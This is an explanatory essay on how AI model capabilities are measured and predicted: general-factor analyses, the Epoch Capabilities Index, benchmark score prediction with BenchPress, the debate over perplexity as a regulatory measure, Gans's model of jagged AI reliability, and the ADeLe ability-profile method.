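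All the benchmarks count positively towards this main dimension, which is why researchers call it general capability or the *general factor*. In tests of human intelligence, the corresponding component usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation, according to Krakauer. The people in those studies are all from one era, whereas the AI models range from early, weak systems to recent, strong ones, so this comparison doesn't show that the models have more general intelligence than people.

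### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension explains most of the scores, it makes sense to measure it directly. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which had combined 39 benchmarks when Epoch analysed its components. The index gives each model a single capability number and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

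This is a form of the ability model, but the index estimates difficulty from how AI models perform, so it avoids human projection.

The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, the curve gives expected scores of 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73% for GPT-5. With a slope of 0.3, the expected scores would be 5% and 95%. The same gap in general capability can make a moderate difference to scores on one task and a much larger difference on another.

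The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) closely tracks most of the benchmarks that go into it. The median rank correlation between the index and a benchmark is 0.90, though this is partly because each benchmark contributes to the index, and the lowest is 0.46. Epoch warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and gives the example of a model with a general ECI of 155 whose mathematics scores match those expected of a model at 160.

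### What one dimension leaves out

Besides general capability, Epoch AI found one other component that was borderline significant. Models at one end of it were relatively good at operating a computer and working as an agent, and relatively bad at video, visual reasoning and the hardest mathematics. The five models at that end were all versions of Claude, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness". An evaluator who inferred an early Claude model's mathematical ability from its agentic work would have tended to overestimate it.

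Other studies found different second components. In published scores for 84 models, the second component contrasted long documents and coding with web research and competition mathematics. Shi and colleagues found one that completely separated models running in their own developer's *harness*, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, from the same models running in a shared one. The second component depends on which models and benchmarks the researchers include, so there is probably no fixed second ability that evaluators could measure alongside the general factor.

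The more important issue is why a general factor exists, and Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

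In the deep world, an evaluator can generalize from a model's scores to almost any other skill, but in the contingent world the correlations hold only among skills that developers have worked on. A skill nobody has tested is then more likely to be one nobody has trained. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, though that training could still improve other skills. Karpathy's view that models improve most at what developers train them on also fits the contingent world better.

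Evaluators could find out by giving models an unusual test that their developers haven't trained them for and seeing whether the scores follow general capability. But Epoch points out that outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what it was trained on.

Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this by adapting three psychological tests for ten models. The models' average scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, which supports the deep view. But scores on one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average. With just ten models, the true correlation for the puzzles could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

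### Predicting scores from other scores

The most practical way to test how well a model's scores generalize is to hide some of them and try to predict them from the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, did this at Microsoft Research with published results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible model-benchmark pairs (23.3%) had a score. Filling in the gaps in a partly filled table is called matrix completion, which film websites also use to guess how users would rate films they have not seen.

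Their method, BenchPress, first converts each percentage s into log-odds, log(s / (100 − s)). A rise from 95% to 98% then counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 72%, which compensates for the way scores bunch up near the top. It puts all benchmarks on a common scale and predicts each missing score as:

overall average + model's difference from it + benchmark's difference from it + adjustment

The model's difference reflects how good it is in general, and the benchmark's difference reflects how easy the test is. The adjustment allows for models that are better at some kinds of test than at others. To calculate this adjustment, BenchPress gives each model and each benchmark two numbers, multiplies the matching pairs and adds the products. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two because using more made the predictions of hidden scores worse. BenchPress then converts the result back into a percentage.

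When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. It also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a benchmark 84% of the time, and 92% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report a smaller median error, 3.93 points, when BenchPress reconstructs the rest of the table from five benchmarks. This result is less impressive than it looks, because they counted the five known scores as predictions with no error and chose those benchmarks because they predicted this same table well.

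A test on newly released models has a similar problem. For each of 27 models, BenchPress used only data from before the model's release. Its median error was 9.2 points when given one of the model's scores, 4.8 when given five and 2.6 when given ten. The known scores again count as errors of zero. If a model has 21 scores and BenchPress is given ten, then ten of the 21 errors are zero and the median is the smallest of the other 11. A few scores clearly help, but users should expect an error of more than 2.6 points on an unseen benchmark.

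The researchers also looked at what makes a score easy to predict. Hiding benchmarks whose scores correlated at 0.85 or more with the target's made the predictions worse, but hiding every benchmark on the same topic made no detectable difference. This agrees with Epoch's finding that categories matter little, and suggests that an evaluator should look for tests whose scores have correlated with the target's in the past, rather than tests that appear similar.

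A language model can make such predictions too. Given the scores of five similar models, GPT-5.5 predicted hidden scores with a median error of 3.5 points when the models and benchmarks were named and 4.7 points when they were not. The names may have helped because they indicated what the benchmarks involve, or because GPT-5.5 had memorized some of the results.

### Where the predictions failed

Published scores come from many sources, and differences in testing software alone can change a score by more than five points. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by testing eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic themselves on 54 benchmarks. They ran each model in both its developer's harness and a shared one. The tests cost more than $300,000. They then hid half the scores and predicted them with an earlier version of the BenchPress method.

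BenchPress's typical error was 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 6 percentage points. Guessing each benchmark's average would have given a typical error of 0.117. Knowing a model's other scores cut the error by almost half, which is useful but less impressive than the 6-point figure might suggest on its own. The table also contained every model twice, once for each harness. When BenchPress predicted a model's score in one harness, it often had the same model's score on the same benchmark in the other, so a completely new model would be harder to predict.

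The typical error also hides large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalFix | repairing short programs | 0.004 |
| BigCodeBench | programming with many functions | 0.031 |
| LAB-Bench | biology research | 0.168 |
| FinanceAgent | financial analysis | 0.202 |
| ResearchCodeBench | coding from research papers | 0.221 |

An error of 0.2 means predicting 60% for a model that scores 40% or 80%. A bank that relied on the prediction instead of the finance test could easily buy the wrong model.

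Some of the most accurate predictions may be less meaningful than the least accurate ones, because a benchmark is easy to predict when all the models score about the same. On 13 of the 54 benchmarks, the best models score above 90%. HumanEvalFix's tiny prediction error may be partly due to models' scores differing so little. A benchmark's difficulty is not a good guide to its predictability either. Shi and colleagues found that some hard benchmarks, including BigCodeBench, were largely predictable from others, while benchmarks of specialized skills were difficult to predict whether they were hard or easy.

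### Why the correlations look stronger than they are

Models from different years differ on almost everything, which inflates the correlations. Imagine ten old models that average 20% on both a coding test and a law test, and ten new ones that average 80% on both. Within each group, scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and coding is unrelated to law. The correlation across all 20 models is nevertheless:

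30² / (30² + 10²) = 0.9

Here 30 is each group's distance from the overall average of 50. Someone could safely use coding scores to infer how an old model compares with a new one on law, but would learn nothing from them about how two new models compare on law.

Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this weakness. One of its benchmarks, METR's Time Horizons, includes models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Krakauer tried to separate the generations by analysing four benchmarks within each period. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. Skills may be becoming less closely linked, but the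 64% is weak evidence either way, because an analysis of four models can produce only three components, and the first would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

Shi and colleagues' eight models were all fairly recent, yet the main component still accounted for 74% of the variation, so release dates cannot be the whole explanation. However, the eight included small models such as GPT-5 nano alongside much larger ones such as GPT-5.4, and a difference in size can have the same effect as a difference in age. An evaluator needs to know the correlation among the models they are choosing between. If these are all leading models of the same year, it is probably well below 0.73.

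Benchmarks are not a random sample of skills. Epoch AI looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable and widely used, and developers can train their models to do well on popular tests. Both could make benchmark scores more closely related than skills in general. Published scores are not a random sample of results either, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos could test BenchPress only on those. If developers tend to leave out embarrassing results, the missing scores will be lower than BenchPress predicts, and its measured error would not reveal this.

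Finally, a high rank correlation between two skills doesn't show how well a model will score on the second. Suppose that three models score 95%, 93% and 90% on a coding test and 40%, 20% and 5% on a bookkeeping test. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, but even the best coder fails most of the bookkeeping test. BenchPress predicts both scores and ranks, but only for benchmarks that other models have already taken. For a task that no model has attempted, evaluators can't estimate a score from a correlation and need another basis, such as an analysis of the abilities the task requires.

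It is even harder to say how much better one model is than another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no measure on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree does on a thermometer. ECI is linear by construction, but Epoch acknowledges that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to it. Similarly, "two standard deviations above average" in the drafting example compares a model with other models but does not show whether a lawyer could use its drafts.

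### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, the leading developers began to argue about whether a single number could be good enough to regulate AI progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a very large body of data. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next, then:

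loss = −(average of ln p)

perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better; a model with a perplexity of 2.5 is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment as if choosing between 2.5 equally likely options. Pachocki argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from this training, and that other techniques mostly make use of that intelligence. Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

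Perplexity has an advantage over benchmark averages because nobody has to decide which skills to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan argued that developers would respond to a limit on pretraining alone by doing more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. He also noted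 that the two companies' curves are not comparable because each company measures loss on its own code.

Two models can have the same perplexity but different capabilities. The Rupture Brief reports that, in Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI trained o1 to reason before answering, and the whole difference in their scores arose after pretraining.

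In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, ECI rose about 52% as fast as it did for the best such models overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. Ivanov considers it far from certain that the same is true of the leading closed models, but if it is, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

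The objection is stronger for someone judging a particular skill. Perplexity is an incomplete measure of general capability, but even a perfect one would leave the spread of at least 0.52 standard deviations calculated above. Later training also changes some skills more than others. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore have quite different capability profiles.

### When a prediction can replace a test

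Running every test is expensive, so evaluators will sometimes have to rely on predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a predicted score is most reliable when:

- many other models have taken the benchmark, and scores on at least one other benchmark closely follow its scores;
- the evaluator already has several scores for the model itself;
- the data include recent models, and at least one with a very similar capability profile.

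They combined signs like these with a check on whether different prediction methods agreed. Among the fifth of predictions that this approach rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points, compared with 4.6 across all predictions. Errors for individual models differed by a factor of about 40, so checking each prediction's reliability is better than relying on the overall figure.

Whether an error of a few points matters depends on the decision. If a firm needs a model that scores at least 70%, a prediction of 90% with a likely range of 82% to 95% is probably good enough, but a prediction of 74% with a range of 62% to 84% is not. Assuming that the test would settle the matter, skipping it makes sense when:

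chance of a wrong decision × cost of a wrong decision < cost of the test

If a test costs $2,000 and a mistake costs $50,000, skipping the test saves money only when the chance of a wrong decision is below 4%. A researcher choosing which of 20 experimental versions of a model to study further can accept a much higher risk, because later tests will catch most mistakes. A hospital choosing a model to advise on drug doses can't accept that risk, and neither can a developer checking whether a model is dangerous.

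Predictions are also a poor substitute for testing a specialized skill, as the results for finance and biology suggest, or for testing a model trained in a new way. A predicted score also reflects any faults in the benchmark. When Shi and colleagues checked the hardest tasks in their collection, human reviewers rejected about a third of the candidate tasks they saw because the tasks were broken rather than difficult. A model may fail such tasks however capable it is, in which case even an accurate prediction of its score would understate its ability.

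## Why can a high average score mislead about the next task?

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, but a user has to decide whether to trust the AI with one. The average will mislead that user if the AI's weak areas make up more of their work than of the test. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) calculates that, under his main assumptions, users face on average twice the error that a certain kind of test would measure. The general point is sound, but the factor of two is much less certain because it depends on how the test is built and what people use the AI for, and Gans does not estimate it from data.

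### A bridge with uneven spans

Gans compares an AI to a bridge. The pylons are tasks for which the AI has the right answer, and the planks between them are tasks where it has to guess from the nearest right answers. Longer planks sag more. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends only 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is:

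0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

If the walker can accept an average of up to 6 metres, the engineer's figure wrongly suggests that they should cross.

The *inspection paradox* is that a random point is more likely to fall in a long interval than a short one, because long intervals take up more room. For example, people who turn up at a bus stop at random times tend to arrive during the longer gaps between buses.

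### From gaps to errors

In the mathematical version, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's right answer is a number that wanders at random along the line. The right answers to two tasks a distance D apart differ by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and variance D, so the right answer to one task becomes a worse guide to the other as D grows.

The AI has right answers at scattered points. Between two of these points it draws a straight line from one answer to the other, which is the best guess it can make. For a task at distance d from the left end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error (Gans calls it the error variance) is:

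error = d(X − d) / X

The error is zero at either end of the gap and largest in the middle, where it reaches 0.5 for the 2-metre span and 2 for the 8-metre span. Across the whole gap, d(X − d) averages X²/6, so the average error is:

X / 6

Gans then places the known points at random, with an average of λ points per unit of length. The average gap is 1/λ. From a randomly chosen task, however, the next known point to the right is on average 1/λ away, and so is the next one to the left. The gap around the task therefore averages 2/λ. Dividing both lengths by 6 gives:

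average error over gaps = 1/(6λ)

average error over tasks = 1/(3λ)

With other kinds of spacing, the second average is (1 + CV²) times the first, where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. Evenly spaced points have a CV of 0, so the two averages are equal. The bridge has a CV of 3/5, so the ratio is 1.36, or 6.8/5. Random spacing has a CV of 1 and a ratio of 2, and the ratio can be far higher if a few gaps are enormous.

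### When to rely on an AI without seeing its gaps

Gans sets the value of using the AI for a task at 1 − error/q and the value of not using it at 0, where q is the amount of error the user can tolerate. This tolerance is high if a right answer would be a big improvement on what the user could get without the AI, and low if errors would do a lot of harm.

A user who can't see the gaps has to use the AI for every task or for none. Gans calls the first choice blind adoption. It makes sense only if the average error over tasks is no more than q:

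q ≥ 1/(3λ)

Suppose λ is 1 and a firm can tolerate an error of 0.25. The average error over gaps is 1/6, so if the firm relies on that figure, it expects to gain 0.33 per task. But the average error over tasks is 1/3, so the firm loses 0.33 per task. Managers who saw the test results would be pleased with the AI and the staff who use it would not, though both groups would have read their own evidence correctly.

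This rule treats harm as proportional to the expected squared error. But in fields like law or medicine, one very bad area may do more harm than many mediocre ones, so Gans adds a penalty that grows with the square of the expected error. For that penalty, averaging over randomly spaced gaps understates the harm by a factor of three. A user with a lot at stake may do better with an AI that has a worse average but fewer very weak areas.

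### More training, or training in the right place

If the bridge has twice as many pylons, with spans of 1 and 4 metres, the average span under the walker falls from 6.8 metres to 3.4. The walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer spans, and the average span under the walker is still 1.36 times the ordinary average span. In Gans's model, more training likewise lowers the AI's error but leaves its relative unevenness unchanged. He suggests that this helps explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

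The unchanged unevenness is an assumption, though, since Gans defines scaling as adding more points in the same random way. A developer can also aim training at known weaknesses, which he treats separately. The bridge shows how much the location matters:

| Change to each 10 metres of bridge | Spans (m) | Average span | Average under the walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 8 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| One pylon added to the short span | 1, 1, 8 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
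| One pylon added to the long span | 2, 4, 4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Twice as many pylons | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Adding one pylon in the middle of the long span helps the walker almost as much as doubling the number of pylons. But a new pylon shortens the average span by the same amount wherever it goes, so a developer whose customers look only at that average has little reason to fix the worst gap first.

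Measurements of real models have not shown whether relative unevenness stays constant. Morris and colleagues calculated a jaggedness index for two Gemini models, and it fell from one generation to the next. But the index measures the absolute spread of scores. In Gans's model, the absolute spread of errors also shrinks with more training, so a falling index is consistent with his assumption that relative unevenness stays constant.

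### What it is worth to know where the gaps are

An AI may be worth using on selected tasks even when it is not worth using blindly. The walker's limit of 6 metres corresponds to a q of 1, at which blind use of the original bridge loses 0.13 per task. A user who relies on the same AI only for tasks on the short spans gains 0.13, averaged over all tasks. The error is also below 1 on the first and last 1.2 metres of each long span, and including those tasks raises the gain to 0.24.

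With randomly spaced points, knowing the expected error of each task is most valuable when using the AI blindly would just break even on average. According to Gans's formulas, a user with this knowledge would then rely on the AI for about 60% of tasks and gain about a third as much as from an AI that never made mistakes. If the AI is much worse, few tasks are worth giving it, and if it is much better, there are few to avoid. Gans concludes that human checking is most valuable for systems that are almost good enough. These figures assume a perfect signal of reliability, and a noisy confidence score would be less valuable.

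Most users have no such signal and have to learn from experience. Gans treats this as drawing a map of the AI's reliability, in which every answer the user checks is also informative about similar tasks. For one common family of maps, the remaining uncertainty about the least familiar tasks after t checks falls roughly in proportion to:

t^(−2ν / (2ν + k))

Here ν is how smooth the map is, and k is the number of ways in which tasks can vary. When ν is 1.5, halving the uncertainty takes about 2.5 times as many checks if tasks vary in one way, but about 20 times as many if they vary in ten. A person may learn an AI's limits quickly if they use it for one standard form, but may never learn them if they ask it about everything.

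Gans calls this result a speed limit, but it guarantees only that uncertainty falls at least this fast for a user who always tests the tasks they are least sure about. It doesn't rule out faster learning. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) gives further support by studying software that chooses an AI model for each question by looking at similar past questions. The number of past questions needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions along which questions vary. Real users probably learn more slowly than Gans's ideal learner, since participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment revised their beliefs only about half as much as they should have.

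Users may also stop learning what an AI can do, like the firm in Dreyfuss and Raux's model that never uses its AI. If a new version improves only on tasks very different from those they still give it, they will never discover the improvement.

### Do real tests average over gaps?

The doubling occurs only if the test gives every gap equal weight, regardless of length. Gans acknowledges that the difference disappears if the test samples evenly from the whole range of tasks, because longer gaps then get a larger share of the questions.

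He argues that many benchmarks come close to weighting gaps equally, including GLUE, an early collection of language tests that gives each task about the same weight in the overall score. But a subject or type of task can contain more than one gap. Chemistry presumably contains many, of different lengths, and questions spread across it would land in the long ones more often, just as users' questions do. Weighting subjects equally produces the full doubling only if each subject is a single gap.

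More plausibly, test writers choose topics that the training data also cover well. That would also make a score too optimistic, but there is no reason to expect the error to be exactly a factor of two.

### Do people's tasks fall where the AI is weak?

Gans assumes that users bring tasks from every part of the line equally often, but real users bring some tasks more often than others, and the mix can change within months. Anthropic (2026) sorted a sample of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, into more than 3,000 work tasks. In November 2025, the ten most common tasks accounted for 24% of conversations. In a later report, Anthropic (2026) found that this share had fallen to 19% by February, partly because coding work had moved from the chat service to its programming interface.

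Uneven use can reverse the paradox. A walker who somehow spent 80% of the time on the short spans would experience an average of 3.2 metres, less than the engineer's 5. In a retitled version of the paper, Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, states the condition more generally: an AI does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when an organization's most-used tasks are the ones the AI handles worst. For a set of task categories, the difference can be written as:

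error in use − error on the test = sum of (share of use − share of test) × error in that category

This requires only that the error in each category is the same in use as on the test, with no need for a line or random gaps. A firm could calculate it from its own mix of tasks and the AI's score in each category. A longer test with the wrong mix would not help. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) gives an example, using people's ratings of chatbot conversations, in which the bias from poor sampling remains as the sample grows.

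Anthropic's data offer mixed hints about whether people mostly use AI where it is weak. Claude itself judged that 61% of software development conversations had succeeded, compared with 78% of conversations about personal tasks. This fits Gans's concern because coding is the most common use, although people may bring harder problems when they code.

People choose which tasks to give an AI. Anthropic points out that if they avoid tasks they expect it to fail, its success in use will overstate its ability across all the tasks they might have brought. Requests through the programming interface succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, the estimate was about 19 hours, though this is an extrapolation. On a fixed set of software tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the same success rate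 at only about 2 hours.

These comparisons do not measure how much users' choices matter, because the tasks were different, Claude graded its own work, and people on Claude.ai could correct mistakes as they worked. But if users avoid likely failures, they resemble Gans's informed user more than his blind one, and his factor of two would not apply to them.

### Are nearby tasks equally reliable?

Gans's model also assumes that an AI's reliability is similar on similar tasks. Research on *routers*, programs that send each question to the AI model likely to answer it best, provides a partial test of this. A simple router finds the past questions closest in meaning to the new one and checks which models answered them correctly. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), this method scored 0.768 at ranking models for a given question on one benchmark, while 11 other routers scored between 0.762 and 0.772.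 *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* finds that models' rankings on two questions agree less the further apart the questions are.

Similar questions seem to produce similar results, but perhaps only because they are the same type of question. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) reports that, on two benchmarks, 95.5% and 97.3% of the 100 past questions closest to each new one came from the same family of questions. Choosing the model with the best record on that family worked almost as well as more elaborate methods. An AI's reliability might therefore change abruptly from one type of task to another, rather than decline gradually as Gans assumes. But none of these studies measured how far a question was from an AI's training data, which is the distance that matters in Gans's model.

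Gans's model also poorly explains one of the failures that motivated it, in which an AI answers a prompt correctly but fails when the user changes a few words. In the model, error changes continuously along the line, so two almost identical tasks have almost the same error. A small rewording could turn a right answer into a wrong one only if the first answer was barely acceptable or the new words moved the task far along the line. The gaps better describe whole areas in which an AI is weak.

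## Can a measured profile of abilities predict performance on new tasks?

A measured profile of abilities can predict performance on new tasks to a useful extent, but the predictions get worse as the tasks become less like those already tested. The best-developed method is ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels). It rates how much of various abilities a question demands, then uses a model's record on questions with similar demands to predict whether the model will answer correctly. ADeLe needs only the question and the model's record on other questions, so it can make predictions even for a task no model has attempted.

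In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Nature published the paper in April 2026, but a preprint appeared in March 2025. The strongest model tested was OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current models.

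### Rating what a question demands

ADeLe has 18 scales:

- Eleven cover thinking and language: attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, abstraction and learning, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one does and doesn't know, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, and spatial and physical reasoning.
- Five cover knowledge: everyday life, and the natural, social, formal and applied sciences. Formal sciences include mathematics, and applied sciences include medicine and law.
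- Two cover other things that make a question harder. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks, and volume is how long a competent person would need to answer it.

Volume is separate because ten simple sums, marked as one question, are harder to get entirely right than one sum but need no more mathematical ability. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

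Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can meet a demand at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, one in 1,000 at level 4 and one in 10,000 at level 5. For knowledge, the five levels correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and a graduate degree. GPT-4o rated every question in the study on every scale, which produced 289,944 ratings. For each rating, it read a written description of each level, with three examples, and chose the level that fitted the question best. Nobody measured what share of people could actually answer the questions.

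### From answers to an ability profile

The next step is to measure how often a model succeeds at each level of demand. This is difficult because most questions demand several things at once, and a model may fail a chemistry question because of the arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues therefore count a question towards a scale only if none of its other demands is higher than its demand on that scale. They fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates, and the model's ability is roughly the level at which its chance of success is 50%. For example, Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences, so it will usually succeed at level 3 and fail at level 5.

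The 18 abilities make up the model's ability profile, a capability profile measured in levels of demand. In these profiles, larger models knew more, and models trained to reason before answering were better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds.

The profile depends only on the model's own answers, unlike the general factor, which depends on which models the researchers compare. In a note arguing for wider use of the method, the ADeLe Team points out that an ability shared by every model in a sample, or missing from every one, causes no differences between them, so factor analysis would not detect it.

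Profiles can help explain why a model does well on one test and badly on another that supposedly measures the same skill. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. Zhou and colleagues found that the easy half mostly demands reasoning at about level 3 and the hard half at level 4. The model's ability lies around these levels, so a modest rise in demand lowers its score sharply. A much stronger or weaker model would show a smaller drop. This explains scores that were already known, which is easier than predicting unknown ones.

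### One question, step by step

One of the paper's examples is a question about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o rated the question's demands at 5 for applied sciences, 4 for natural sciences, and 3 for verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and atypicality. It gave six other scales a 2, two a 1 and five a 0. When the researchers measure a model's abilities, they count this question only towards applied sciences, its highest demand.

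Now imagine a model with an ability of 4 on every scale. The simplest way to predict its success is to put the gap between ability and demand on each scale into the same S-shaped curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, with a slope of 1:

| Demand | Chance of meeting it | Number of scales |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 5 |
| 1 | 95% | 2 |
| 2 | 88% | 6 |
| 3 | 73% | 3 |
| 4 | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 27% | 1 |

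Zhou and colleagues combine these chances with a type of average that gives extra weight to low values. If guessing is left out, the result is about 81%, which looks far too high for a model with a 27% chance of meeting the question's main demand. The model has ability to spare on 16 scales, and these keep the average high despite the one scale on which it falls short. Multiplying the 18 chances gives only 2%, which is probably too low because it treats the demands as independent.

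The average is still useful for ranking questions by how likely the model is to get them right, but its probabilities were typically about 11 percentage points off. For their main results, the researchers instead trained a *random forest* for each model, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts questions into groups by rules such as "applied sciences above 4" and uses the model's success rate in each group as its prediction. The forest averages these predictions. For the question about the 58-year-old man, the result would depend mainly on how the model had done on other questions with similar ratings.

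The random forest learns from the ratings and the model's past answers, and doesn't use the ability profile. Microsoft's general-audience summary, *ADeLe*, describes the predictions as a comparison of the profile with a task's demands, which fits the simple average better than the more accurate random forest.

### How accurate are the predictions?

The researchers measured accuracy mainly by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is easiest to understand as a probability:

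AUC = chance that a random success had a higher prediction than a random failure

Suppose a predictor gives a 90% and a 60% chance of success on two questions that the model gets right, and 70% and 20% on two that it gets wrong. The success has the higher prediction in three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing at random or predicting the model's average score for every question gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

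The table shows the average AUC across the 15 models, weighted toward the more capable ones. "Familiar tasks" means new questions from tasks that the predictor had trained on. For the other two columns, the researchers held back whole tasks or whole benchmarks from training.

| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
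| The question's text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| An average of the meanings of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The full set of ratings gave the best predictions on unfamiliar questions. Its probabilities were also fairly reliable. On average, they differed from actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 points on new benchmarks for the fine-tuned language model.

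These figures are AUCs, not percentages of correct predictions. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted success would be right 71% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5. Microsoft says the method predicted new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o, but that number appears to be GPT-4o's AUC on familiar tasks.

The last row of the table, which uses a single difficulty rating, is a better test of whether a detailed profile is worth having. GPT-4o produced this rating when asked how difficult each question was, from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, that one number provided about four fifths of the full method's improvement over guessing. Most of what can be predicted there seems to depend on how hard a question is, and the kind of difficulty adds a smaller amount. Using only the six most informative ratings gave an AUC of 0.74 on new benchmarks,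 almost as good as using all 19.

A high AUC can also come from distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose half of the questions are school arithmetic, which a model nearly always gets right, and half are olympiad problems, which it nearly always gets wrong. A predictor given only which half a question comes from will have an AUC close to 1, but can't predict which olympiad problems the model will solve. The figures for familiar tasks pool all the benchmarks, so this effect probably raises them somewhat. A lawyer who wants to know which of 50 similar contracts a model will misread should expect less help than an AUC of 0.84 suggests.

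For the same reason, AUCs from different studies are hard to compare. Work in 2026 on finer-grained abilities reached a mean AUC of 0.77 to 0.86 when predicting performance on items from another benchmark. This is higher than ADeLe's 0.75, but the difference could come as much from the choice of questions and models as from the finer-grained abilities.

### How new were the new tasks?

The held-back tasks were often similar to the tasks used for training. Fourteen of the 63 tasks are subjects within MMLU-Pro, so a predictor tested on physics could have trained on chemistry and engineering questions in the same format. The new benchmarks are a stricter test, but six of the 20 come from one collection of questions about time. Real work will often differ more from the training tasks than either the held-back tasks or the new benchmarks do.

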